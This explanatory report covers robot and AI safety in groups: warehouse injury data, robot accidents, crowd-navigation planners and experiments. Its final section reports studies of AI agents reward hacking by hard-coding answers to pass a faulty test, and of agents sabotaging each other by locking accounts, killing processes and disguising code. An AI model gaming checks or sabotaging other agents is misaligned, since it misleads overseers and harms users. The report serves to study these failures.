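George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* reports that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. An injury counted as severe if it made somebody miss work, as broken bones and bad falls often do. Non-severe injuries were mainly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often led to lighter duties but not missed work. The increase in non-severe injuries was especially sharp in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays.

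The drop in severe injuries is plausible, because the robots take over heavy lifting and long walks. But Amazon didn't choose at random which warehouses got robots. Robotic warehouses may also differ in age, size or workforce, any of which could affect injuries. Burtch and colleagues therefore describe both results as associations.

### Is the pace to blame?

Reveal's *Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an investigation based on Amazon's internal records, reports that pickers had previously handled about 100 items an hour, but managers at robotic warehouses expected up to 400. At 400 an hour, a picker has an average of nine seconds per item, down from 36. Pickers no longer have to walk for miles, but walking also gave their arms and backs a rest.

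A test with one robot wouldn't produce this pace. Suppose a robot takes three minutes to fetch a pod and return for the next, and the picker takes two items from each pod. One robot can then supply 40 items an hour, and the picker spends most of the time waiting. Ten robots can supply 400, with each behaving exactly as it did in the solo test. The picker comes under strain only when there are enough robots and managers raise the target to match.

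Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the team at a site achieves in a given week, so that it asks only for what the vast majority can do. If so, workers who hurry to meet their targets may also help to raise them for their colleagues.

Burtch and colleagues found evidence that the faster pace explains at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries. Workers' online posts are consistent with this. People at robotic warehouses described the job as less exhausting but more repetitive, with targets in some cases two to three times as high as at traditional sites.

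The rise in injuries during busy periods is weaker evidence, because other things change in those weeks too. In June 2019, according to Reveal, Amazon's own safety staff predicted more injuries during Prime Day week at robotic warehouses in the north-east because of compulsory overtime and the arrival of 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers at each site. Tired workers, new workers and people in a more crowded building might all get hurt more often even if the pace stayed the same. To isolate the effect of pace, Amazon would need to lower the target at a warehouse while keeping its robots, staff and hours the same.

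Amazon began an internal study called Project Elderwand around 2021. It found that workers who took items from robotic shelves were more likely to injure their backs the more items they picked in a shift, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024). The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), written by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff, adds that the project identified an upper limit for picking, that workers regularly exceeded it, and that Amazon declined to impose it.

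Amazon responds that it tested enforced breaks and they didn't work. According to the Senate report, too, short breaks had no effect on strains. But Amazon apparently never tested the lower limit, and the trial of breaks doesn't show whether that would work.

A rougher before-and-after comparison comes from 2020, when Amazon stopped disciplining workers for missing targets during the early months of the pandemic. *The Injury Machine*, a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of four unions, puts Amazon's injury rate that year at 6.6 per 100 full-time workers, the lowest in five years. Amazon resumed the discipline that October, and the rate rose to 7.9 in 2021. That pattern would be expected if the pace of work causes injuries, but the pandemic changed so much else in warehouses that the comparison is only weak evidence.

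Amazon has two better arguments. Inspectors in Washington State cited the company for a hazardous pace of work, but after six weeks of testimony a judge threw out the citations because the state hadn't proved that the pace was hazardous, and the decision was upheld on appeal. Amazon also says that its US injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries got faster.

The ruling seriously weakens the claim that the case against the pace of work is already proven. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If so, the trend is little evidence of what happens when pickers have to work faster. Pace is still the best explanation for many of the extra strains, though nobody has measured how many.

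### Why the injury counts disagree

Other counts of injuries at Amazon seem to contradict the 40% drop, and one contradicts the increase in minor injuries.

| Source | Years | Injuries counted | Warehouses compared | Result at robotic warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Those that caused missed work, and those that didn't | More than 140 Amazon sites | 40% fewer severe, 77% more non-severe |
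| Reveal | 2016–2019 | Those that caused missed work or restricted duties | Sites for small and medium-sized items | Over 50% more |
| Strategic Organizing Center | 2021 | All that required more than first aid | 55 robotic and 14 non-robotic sites for small and medium-sized items | 28% more |
| Amazon | 2022 | All that required more than first aid, and those that caused missed work | Robotic and non-robotic sites, types not specified | Fewer of both, no figures |

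The biggest source of confusion is the word "serious". Reveal counts injuries that put somebody on lighter duties as serious, while Burtch and colleagues would call many of those non-severe. Suppose a traditional warehouse has four injuries per 100 workers that cause missed work and four that lead to lighter duties. A robotic warehouse with 40% fewer of the first and 77% more of the second would have 2.4 and 7.1. Its owner could truthfully advertise a 40% drop in injuries that cause missed work, while a critic using Reveal's definition could report that serious injuries are up by almost a fifth, from 8 to 9.5 per 100 workers.

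But this can't explain the whole disagreement. Those two percentages could produce Reveal's increase of more than 50% only if fewer than a quarter of the serious injuries at traditional warehouses involved missed work. Across Amazon, the share was 78% in 2017 and 44% in 2020, according to the Strategic Organizing Center. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from which warehouses the researchers included and how they adjusted for differences between them.

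Amazon also changed how it handled injured workers during these years. Under a programme called "temporary light duty", people who couldn't do their usual jobs were given other work, such as tagging photos on a computer, instead of staying at home. Amazon's safety director for robotic warehouses wrote in 2019 that the programme could cut both injuries that cause missed work and compensation costs by 70%. As Reveal acknowledges, this can be good for workers, who keep their regular pay. But it also means that an injury that would have counted as severe counts as non-severe, even though the worker is just as badly hurt. If robotic warehouses adopted the programme sooner than traditional ones, that could explain some of the pattern that Burtch and colleagues found.

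The union coalition's 2021 figures give some reason to suspect this. Injuries that caused missed work were about equally common at both kinds of warehouse, at 1.6 per 100 workers with robots and 1.5 without. Injuries that led to lighter duties were much more common with robots, at 4.9 against 3.5. These are raw rates, and 14 non-robotic warehouses is a small group, but they show no sign of a 40% drop in severe injuries. (The coalition's text describes its totals of 7.3 and 5.7 as serious injuries, although they include minor ones. Without the minor ones, the gap is about 30% instead of 28%.)

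The same change complicates Amazon's claims about its progress. Amazon says that between 2019 and 2025, the number of injuries per hour worked in its US warehouses fell by 79% for injuries that caused missed work, but by only 39% for all injuries. The overall rate is a better measure of whether the work became safer, and a 39% drop is still a large improvement. The Nation (2024) reported that 5.1 in 100 Amazon workers had injuries that led to lighter duties, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the warehouse industry.

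Amazon's claim that robotic sites were safer in 2022 doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier counts, since the company may have improved those sites by then. For example, it has redesigned workstations so that people reach and bend less. But Amazon didn't say which sites it compared. If the non-robotic group included warehouses for furniture and other bulky goods, robotic sites would look safer because the people there lifted lighter items. Reveal and the union coalition avoided this problem by comparing warehouses that handle similar items.

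All parties to this dispute have a stake in it. The coalition includes the Teamsters, who want to organise Amazon's workers, and Amazon wants to win public support for its robots. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) reports that Amazon also disputed Reveal's category of serious injuries and said the numbers were inflated by the time Amazon gives workers to recover.

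Comparisons between Amazon and other companies don't show whether robots made warehouses safer either. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) puts Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of its peers, but those companies differ from Amazon in many ways besides their use of robots. The increase in minor injuries at robotic warehouses up to 2021 is fairly well established, but the drop in severe injuries is less certain.

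### A warehouse fire and a can of bear repellent

Two well-known accidents involved robots directly, although in neither case did a robot hit a person.

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, London, owned by the online supermarket Ocado. Robots there run along the top of a grid of stacked crates, and Ocado attributed the fire to a collision between three of them (Bateman, 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). According to the London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021), about 800 staff left before the fire engines arrived, and nobody reported an injury. Around 100 firefighters needed more than 13 hours to get the fire under control. The brigade was still investigating the cause the next day.

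This accident required at least two robots but no people, so one robot running alone on the grid could not have caused it, even over years. Engineers could still have used a single robot to test whether a damaged one catches fire, by driving it into a barrier. That test matters whatever causes the damage. Such a warehouse can also burn without a collision. In 2019 Ocado lost its whole Andover warehouse to a fire that started with an electrical fault, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*.

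The other accident happened on 5 December 2018 at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey. *Bear Repellent Discharge Sends 2 Dozen Amazon Employees to Hospital* (Morris, 2018) reported that day that a can of bear repellent had fallen off a shelf. *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* (Youn, 2018) reported that officials then said an automated machine had accidentally punctured the can. Both accounts may be true if the can fell before the machine hit it. The can released concentrated capsaicin, the substance that makes pepper spray burn, into a confined area on the third floor. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one in critical condition, and medical staff treated about 30 more at the warehouse.

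A machine and a pressurised can were enough to cause the puncture, so engineers could have discovered the danger with one robot in an empty hall if they had thought to put a can in its way. As far as anybody knows, the people nearby didn't make the puncture more likely, but because they were there, it caused more than 50 casualties. If only one person had been working in that area, there might have been only one casualty. In the terms used by Yang and colleagues, the failure was inherited and the crowd amplified the harm.

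The public record of this accident is thin. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) opened an investigation that could take up to six months, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Agency Probing Accident That Sickened Amazon Workers in New Jersey* (2018). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI incidents, still lists the machine's maker as unknown. It also found no mention of harm from AI in Amazon's annual reports filed in February 2018, before the accident, and February 2019, after it.

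### What injury records leave out

The annual injury data that employers send to OSHA show how many injuries of each type occurred at a warehouse and how many hours people worked there, but not whether the warehouse has robots. The Strategic Organizing Center had to work that out from Reveal's list and local news reports.

The data also leave out how many people and robots were nearby when somebody got hurt, and hours worked are a poor substitute. A warehouse with 300 people on one shift records the same number of hours as one with three shifts of 100, but its floor is three times as crowded. Researchers therefore can't use these data to find out whether injuries become more likely as the floor fills up. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury* reports that injuries at Amazon rose by as much as 59% in the busiest periods of 2023, but it is hard to know how much of the increase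 was due to crowding rather than pace, overtime or new staff.

Injury data leave out accidents that injure nobody, such as the Erith fire, and injuries that need only first aid. Three medical providers at a Colorado clinic told Reveal that the clinic's directors had pressed them to avoid treatments that would make Amazon workers' injuries reportable. The clinic's owner denied pressuring them, and Amazon says an OSHA investigation of its record-keeping found only minor clerical errors. Surveys can capture some injuries that employers don't record. For *Pain Points*, Gutelius and Pinto surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers at 451 sites about their health and the intensity of their work.

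Amazon probably already has most of the missing information. Its software must track the robots' locations to direct them, and it also records how many items each worker scans. Employees report near misses and other hazards through an app called Dragonfly. If Amazon matched these records with the time and place of each injury, it could separate the effect of the pace of work from the effect of having more people or robots nearby. The number of people nearby could matter much more for Proteus, which isn't fenced off from people, than for the robots in the older studies.

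## Why do robots that pass one pedestrian safely fail in a crowd?

Many robots plan their paths as if people will keep walking the same way whatever the robot does. This causes few problems with one pedestrian, because the robot has room to go around. In a crowd, it can leave the robot with no path, even when people would have stepped aside. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

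### How a robot freezes

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains this failure. The planner, the software that chooses the robot's path, predicts each pedestrian's path separately. The further ahead it predicts, the less certain each position becomes, so the robot has to avoid a wider area around each person. With enough people, these areas merge. The planner then finds no path that counts as safe, and the robot stops or swerves far out of its way.

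Suppose a robot half a metre wide is driving down a corridor four metres wide. In three seconds it will meet a pedestrian, also half a metre wide, who is walking down the middle. The pedestrian could drift up to 20 centimetres per second to either side, or 60 centimetres by the time they meet, so the robot has to avoid a strip $0.5 + 2 \times 0.6 = 1.7$ metres wide. That leaves 1.15 metres free on each side, which is enough for the robot to pass easily.

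Suppose eight people approach in two rows of four, spread evenly across the corridor. Each row produces four strips 1.7 metres wide, or 6.8 metres in total, which overlap and cover the full width of the corridor, so the planner finds no way through. If the rows are two metres apart, this happens at a density of only one person per two square metres.

### Why better prediction doesn't cure it

Predicting each person's movements more accurately helps in sparse crowds. But even if the planner knew exactly where all eight people would walk, the robot wouldn't fit between them. The four people in a row take up two metres, and the other two metres are split into five gaps of 40 centimetres, each too narrow for a robot 50 centimetres wide.

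Trautman shows that this is a general problem. The planner looks for the path $r$ with the lowest cost, which combines the length of the path with penalties for collisions. With perfect prediction, the cost is

$$c(r, x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the paths of the $n$ pedestrians. If those paths are fixed, another pedestrian can block a route but can never open one. As more people enter the same space, the cost of even the best path therefore rises until no acceptable path is left. Uncertainty only makes this happen sooner.

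Crowds can also make it harder for a robot to work out where it is. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that people may hide all the landmarks a robot uses to find its position on a map. One pedestrian would usually hide only a few.

### Planning for people who make room

People get through rows like these because others make room. If two neighbours in the corridor each move 15 centimetres away from the other, the gap between them widens from 40 to 70 centimetres, and the robot can pass with 10 centimetres to spare on each side.

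Trautman's remedy is to include this in the prediction. Instead of predicting each person separately, the planner estimates how likely each combination of paths is, including the robot's own:

$$P(r, x_1, \dots, x_n) \propto \psi \; P(r)\,P(x_1)\cdots P(x_n)$$

Here $P(x_1)$ is how likely the first person would be to take path $x_1$ if nobody else mattered, and $\psi$ adjusts for the others. To calculate $\psi$, the planner multiplies together one factor for every pair of parties at every moment:

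$$1-\alpha\, e^{-d^2/2h^2}$$

In this factor, $d$ is the distance between the two parties, $h$ sets how much distance they like to keep, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. When two parties are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. If $\alpha$ is 0.99 and they are in the same spot, the factor is 0.01, which makes that combination very unlikely. In the most likely combinations, everybody bends their path a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most likely combination, then observes the crowd again and repeats the calculation.

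In the combined model, the robot and the people around it give way to each other. If somebody keeps walking straight at the robot, its observations eventually outweigh its expectation that the person will move, and it goes around them. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people always give way because it would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

### The cafeteria experiment

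In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this remedy in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. In each run, the robot had to travel six metres through the lunchtime crowd. They attempted around 800 runs over about three months and completed 488. There were signs at the doors about the robot and the filming, but nobody told the customers how to behave.

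A tester stayed within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of somebody and neither was getting out of the other's way. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe, so "unsafe" means that a collision seemed likely, not that the robot hit somebody.

| What steered the robot | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner, which predicted each person separately | 126 | 80 | 63% |
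| Cooperative planner | 89 | 25 | 28% |
| Cooperative planner that also predicted where people were heading, such as the pizza counter | 108 | 21 | 19% |
| Human operator with a remote control | 85 | 0 | 0% |

The researchers treated the human operators' runs as safe by definition, so the operators' perfect score doesn't show how often people steering the robot would have come equally close to a collision.

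The non-cooperative planner had no unsafe runs in the sparsest crowds. It was unsafe more than half the time at densities of 0.3 people per square metre and above, and more than 80% of the time at 0.55 and above. It often tried to avoid everyone by moving along the walls, but the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do this safely. The better cooperative planner was unsafe less than 30% of the time at densities up to 0.65.

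The difference between 63% and 19% exaggerates the benefit of cooperation, because the cooperative planner faced sparse crowds more often. The published results for each density level imply that about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of crowds as the non-cooperative planner. That is still about half of the non-cooperative planner's 63%, which is strong evidence that the way the robot predicted people's responses mattered.

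Cooperation didn't solve the problem in the densest crowds. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners consistently failed, and people found it extremely hard to steer the robot by remote control. Trautman and colleagues say their planner performed comparably with human operators at densities near one person per square metre. Their travel time measurements support this claim much better than their safety results do, since the planner was unsafe in all five of its runs in the two densest groups.

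### Field tests since then

The European project CrowdBot tested robots in denser and less predictable places than most laboratories can offer. For *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation*, Paez-Granados, He and colleagues (2022) drove Qolo, a powered wheelchair that carries its user standing up, through a farmers' market and a Christmas market in Lausanne. In EPFL's *Control for wheelchair robots to mitigate risk of collision in crowds*, Paez-Granados says they used real markets because researchers can't really simulate what people will do when "everyone reacts differently".

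In more than 110 trials, the Qolo robot touched pedestrians or their belongings seven times, and nobody reported an injury. This is encouraging, although Paez-Granados holds patents on Qolo and shares in the company behind it. Crowd density briefly approached one person per square metre, but the averages were much lower, around 0.12 in the main comparison of steering methods.

Another comparison covered 48 runs at different densities. The person on board shared the steering, so these runs are weaker evidence of what the robot would have done alone. The "high" density group averaged 0.26 people per square metre within 2.5 metres of the robot. In that group, the robot took about five times as long as it would have on an empty path, compared with three times in the low-density group. It had three contacts in 20 medium-density runs and none in 13 high-density runs.

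Thirteen runs without contact don't show that the densest crowds were safer, because they are compatible with a contact rate as high as about one run in five, which is above the rate in the medium group. But a denser crowd could plausibly be easier to navigate. In the Christmas market, people often moved in one direction at similar speeds, and the robot could adjust its speed to theirs. Mixed traffic at medium density was harder to navigate.

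Some of the contacts probably came from ordinary limitations of the robot. It couldn't accelerate as quickly as a pedestrian or move sideways, and it sometimes failed to detect people who stood close to another object. Engineers could test for all of these faults with one pedestrian. The robot also drove into the middle of people queuing, a mistake that engineers would need a group to discover.

*HiCrowd* (2026) reports a newer field test, with 20 trials in a science museum on a busy holiday. The robot often had to get past about ten people, and it never hit anyone or froze. But it moved only while a supervisor held its handle, so we can't tell whether visitors made room for the robot or for the supervisor.

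### How dense are the crowds in simulations?

Many newer planners learn to steer by trial and error in simulation. Developers have tested most of them at densities where even the non-cooperative planner in the cafeteria did fairly well. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) lists ten earlier learned planners. For six, the highest density in the original tests was 0.1 people per square metre, and for two others it was 0.22 and 0.4. Developers demonstrated the remaining two in real crowds of more than one person per square metre, but did not run controlled tests at that density.

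Other work uses similar numbers. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) defines 0.2 people per square metre as high density, and *PopNavShift* (2026), a stress test for robot navigation, tests densities only up to the same figure. The head-on encounters in *PopNavShift* include only one pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues say a hospital corridor can reach two people per square metre during a shift change.

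In their own simulation, they trained planners with 11 to 16 people in nine square metres and tested them with up to 21, or 2.33 per square metre. The new planner reached its goal without a collision in 96% of runs with 11 people and 86% with 21. The success rate of SARL, an older learned planner that they retrained for the same crowds, fell from 47% to 10%. ORCA, a conventional method that calculates speeds and directions that avoid collisions, fell from 95% to 75%. It also froze more often as the crowd grew, even though it received everybody's exact position and speed.

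Learned planners can now get through dense crowds most of the time, at least in simulation. But a 14% failure rate is still far too high for a hospital, and the simulated pedestrians follow fixed rules that real people don't.

The same experiments also revealed a failure that has little to do with how people move. This kind of planner has a fixed number of input slots for pedestrians and fills the unused ones with a placeholder. In one version, the slots beyond the sixteenth held only placeholders during training. That planner succeeded in about 95% of runs with 15 people, but its success rate fell to 25% with 17 people, when real data entered the unfamiliar slots, and to 2% with 21. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by always giving the planner only a limited number of the nearest people. They would not have detected the problem without testing the planner in a larger crowd than it had trained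 with.

Researchers also have to decide whether the simulated people should react to the robot. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), 20 people avoid one another but ignore the robot, at a density of about 0.14. Because they ignore it, a planner can't score well by pushing forward and relying on people to move aside. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses unresponsive people for the same reason. All the planners it compares got worse as the crowd grew from 10 people to 30. With 30 people, the best one collided in 12% of runs.

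Like the dummies in car tests, these simulated people don't make room for the robot or step back into its path. They also never stop to film it or block it on purpose.

### How people treat a robot when they are in a group

*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) studied deliberate obstruction. In a Japanese shopping mall, children persistently got in a robot's way, and some kicked or punched it. A statistical model predicted this behaviour from how long the children had been with the robot, how many pedestrians were around and whether adults were close by. The main concern was children without adults in a quiet part of the mall. When the predicted risk was high, the robot moved towards adults or a busier area, which reduced the abuse.

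Some kinds of company caused problems for the robot, but a larger crowd could protect it. A demonstration with one child and a watchful parent would probably show neither effect.

People can also fail to notice a robot in a crowd. The first version of the cafeteria robot had a camera about a metre off the ground and a laptop on top. At densities above 0.3 people per square metre, customers hardly saw it. Trautman and colleagues gave it a body the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and customers responded well. Their cooperative planner needed this change because people can't make room for a robot they haven't seen.

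### A child kicked at a robot show

In early June 2026, news outlets reported that a humanoid robot had kicked a small boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that a large crowd had gathered to watch a martial arts performance, and the boy leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick. Chinese media identified the robot as a Unitree G1. The boy clutched his stomach and crouched down, but reportedly wasn't seriously injured.

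The reports establish that the boy was within reach of a robot performing a kick, but not why the robot failed to stop. Lim notes that humanoids of this kind are still poor at recognising and avoiding sudden changes around them, which is a reasonable explanation but not a finding about this robot. A video of the kick can't show whether the robot had detected the boy or whether an operator could have stopped it in time.

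*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If they are right, the robot carried out its routine correctly and the mistake was to run that routine within reach of spectators. A test with one robot and one child-sized dummy would have been enough to reveal the danger. This is a guess, but the crowd may have made the accident more likely by drawing the boy closer or making him harder to supervise.

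Humanoids also have accidents that don't involve people. In August 2026, a Chinese robot training for a competition slammed into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks (Landymore, 2026, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*).

### Is it safer for a robot to stop?

A robot that freezes could still be safe, even if it isn't useful, and the cafeteria experiment gives this view some support. One planner, which Trautman and colleagues call reactive, drove straight towards its goal and slowed or stopped whenever somebody was in the way. They designed it to be safe in every run, but as a result it couldn't get through crowds with an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. The testers also relied on stopping the robot when another planner got into trouble. For a slow robot in an open hall, where people can see it and walk round it, stopping is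 usually a sensible response to uncertainty.

Stopping is dangerous when people don't expect it or have no room to get past. Paez-Granados and colleagues warn that pedestrians may stumble over a robot that suddenly freezes. Someone walking half a metre behind it at one metre per second has half a second to react. In the corridor example, the robot is wider than every gap between the people, so they have to make room for it even if it stands still. The second row may not see it until the first row parts. At an emergency exit or the end of an escalator, more people would keep arriving behind those who had already stopped.

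People also can't tell whether a motionless robot is switched off or waiting for them to move, as Trautman and colleagues point out. When a collision seemed imminent, their cooperative robot stopped moving forward but kept turning to look for a clear path, which showed people that it was still trying to get somewhere.

CrowdBot's researchers wanted robots to keep up with the crowd. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, cautious robots tend to freeze whenever they sense contact. Qolo's designers gave it a controller that limits the force of a contact and lets the robot slide past the person. But in five of the seven contacts during the Lausanne trials, the rider or a supervisor pressed the emergency stop, and in the other two the robot touched a shopping trolley too lightly to trigger the controller. The trials therefore provide no evidence on whether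 sliding past people is safer than stopping.

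## Do AI agents that behave well alone behave well in groups?

AI agents that behave well alone often don't behave well in groups, although the number of agents seems to matter less than what they can see and how they divide the work. In experiments, agents that usually followed the rules when alone broke them after a teammate cheated successfully, overlooked dangers outside their own part of a job, and sabotaged one another when their instructions conflicted. A lone agent with the same information would have made some of these mistakes too, and some newer models avoid them.

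### A test that no honest program can pass

The largest set of experiments is about *reward hacking*, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. Suppose the program should add two numbers and the faulty test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails that test, so an agent can pass it only by cheating, such as by adding a line that returns 5 when both inputs are 2. The agents had instructions not to do this, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

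Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents, which worked for three rounds and shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. An automatic system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted the cheats and rejected the honest work. Agents cheated 94% of the time when their record contained an accepted cheat, and 4% of the time when it contained only honest work.

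These two figures seem to come from teams whose members wrote the cheats themselves, so they may exaggerate the effect. Some problems are probably more tempting to cheat on than others, and an agent that sees a teammate's cheat is more likely to be working on one of those. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
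|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One cheat still made a large difference to all three models. But Luna cheated in 44% of cases without one, so here the cheat roughly doubled its rate instead of multiplying it by more than 20.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, this time without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

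Some of that difference may come from agents influencing their neighbours instead of being influenced by them. An agent that cheats in one round can lead a neighbour to cheat, then cheat again in the next round, when the neighbour is cheating too. The rise in cheating from round to round is better evidence that it spread. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

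### Did the group cause the cheating?

A third of the agents in Vaid's first teams cheated in the opening round, when the shared record was still empty, so they couldn't have been copying anyone. The cause was one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. A solo test with the team's instructions could therefore have found this problem.

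Even copying didn't depend much on having a teammate. In another experiment, all 84 agents cheated when the accepted cheat appeared as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. An engineer could find most of this weakness by leaving an accepted cheat in a lone agent's files. In a real team, nobody has to plant the cheat, because once one agent has cheated, all the others can see it in the shared record. In the terms Yang and colleagues use for security failures, the group amplifies a weakness that each agent already has.

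Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, almost always labelled "rejected", 59 also cheated. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), code review reduced the number of cheats in the finished work, but the reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

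Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning in the team's chat and 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. A warning in the record itself, above the honest agent's code, made almost no difference, unlike one in the chat.

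Cheating carried over to a new problem when an agent continued in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models have copied cheats. Hu and colleagues trained small models to cheat and gave samples of their code to other models as reference material. Given ten samples of the type of cheat that spread most easily, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. A low rate can also mean that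 a model doesn't know how to use the cheat, but that probably doesn't explain Opus 5.5's result, because it found the faulty test every time.

### Does the size of the group matter?

In Vaid's programming task, cheating depended on exposure to the cheat, not on group size alone. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did. Agents were more likely to cheat if they could see that six honest teammates had failed the test, but even then only 14% did.

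Size does affect other kinds of group behaviour. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied models playing a simple coordination game, in which groups can develop biases that the individual models don't have. The effect of group size was non-linear and differed between models, so larger groups weren't simply more biased. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that in groups of 20 to 500 agents, the tendency to follow the majority stayed about the same or increased slightly with group size.

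Agents in larger groups also had more trouble combining their work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. In larger groups, a smaller share of the agents' code made it into the shared version, with a steep drop for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their code in, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and combined the work successfully, though all the models' games were bad.

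### Missing answers and fighting over code

Four agents can fail to find an answer that is obvious to one agent with all the facts. Suppose they are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about candidate A, and each knows one good thing about candidate B that the others don't. A looks better to each agent, by three points to one, but together they know four good things about B. They will choose correctly only if they mention what the others don't know and take each other's information seriously.

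Anthropic ran 400 discussions of this kind for each model, about hiring, investments and buying property. A lone agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of four agents running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Random guessing would have been correct 50% of the time, but the facts every agent knew pointed to the wrong option.

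The lone agent had information that no single member of the group started with, so the experiment measures how much worse agents choose when the facts are split among them. An agent with only one member's share would presumably choose wrongly too. But companies often split information between agents, because each agent has access to different files or customers.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, part of the same research, Anthropic had three copies of a model convert the same codebase to different programming languages without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's. An agent working alone would have had no one to fight, and if it had received all three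 instructions, it would probably have noticed that they conflicted.

Newer models were much better at ending these fights. Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times with each model. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 usually either imposed an outcome by force or reached no settlement at all, while those running on Mythos 5 agreed a truce 98% of the time. Some of these truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and later reversed it. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. This is a better outcome than sabotage, but two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for.

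Agents can also get in each other's way without any hostility. In another of the experiments, they had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place as often as 30 times a second, which is a reasonable tactic for one agent but fails when every agent uses it. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

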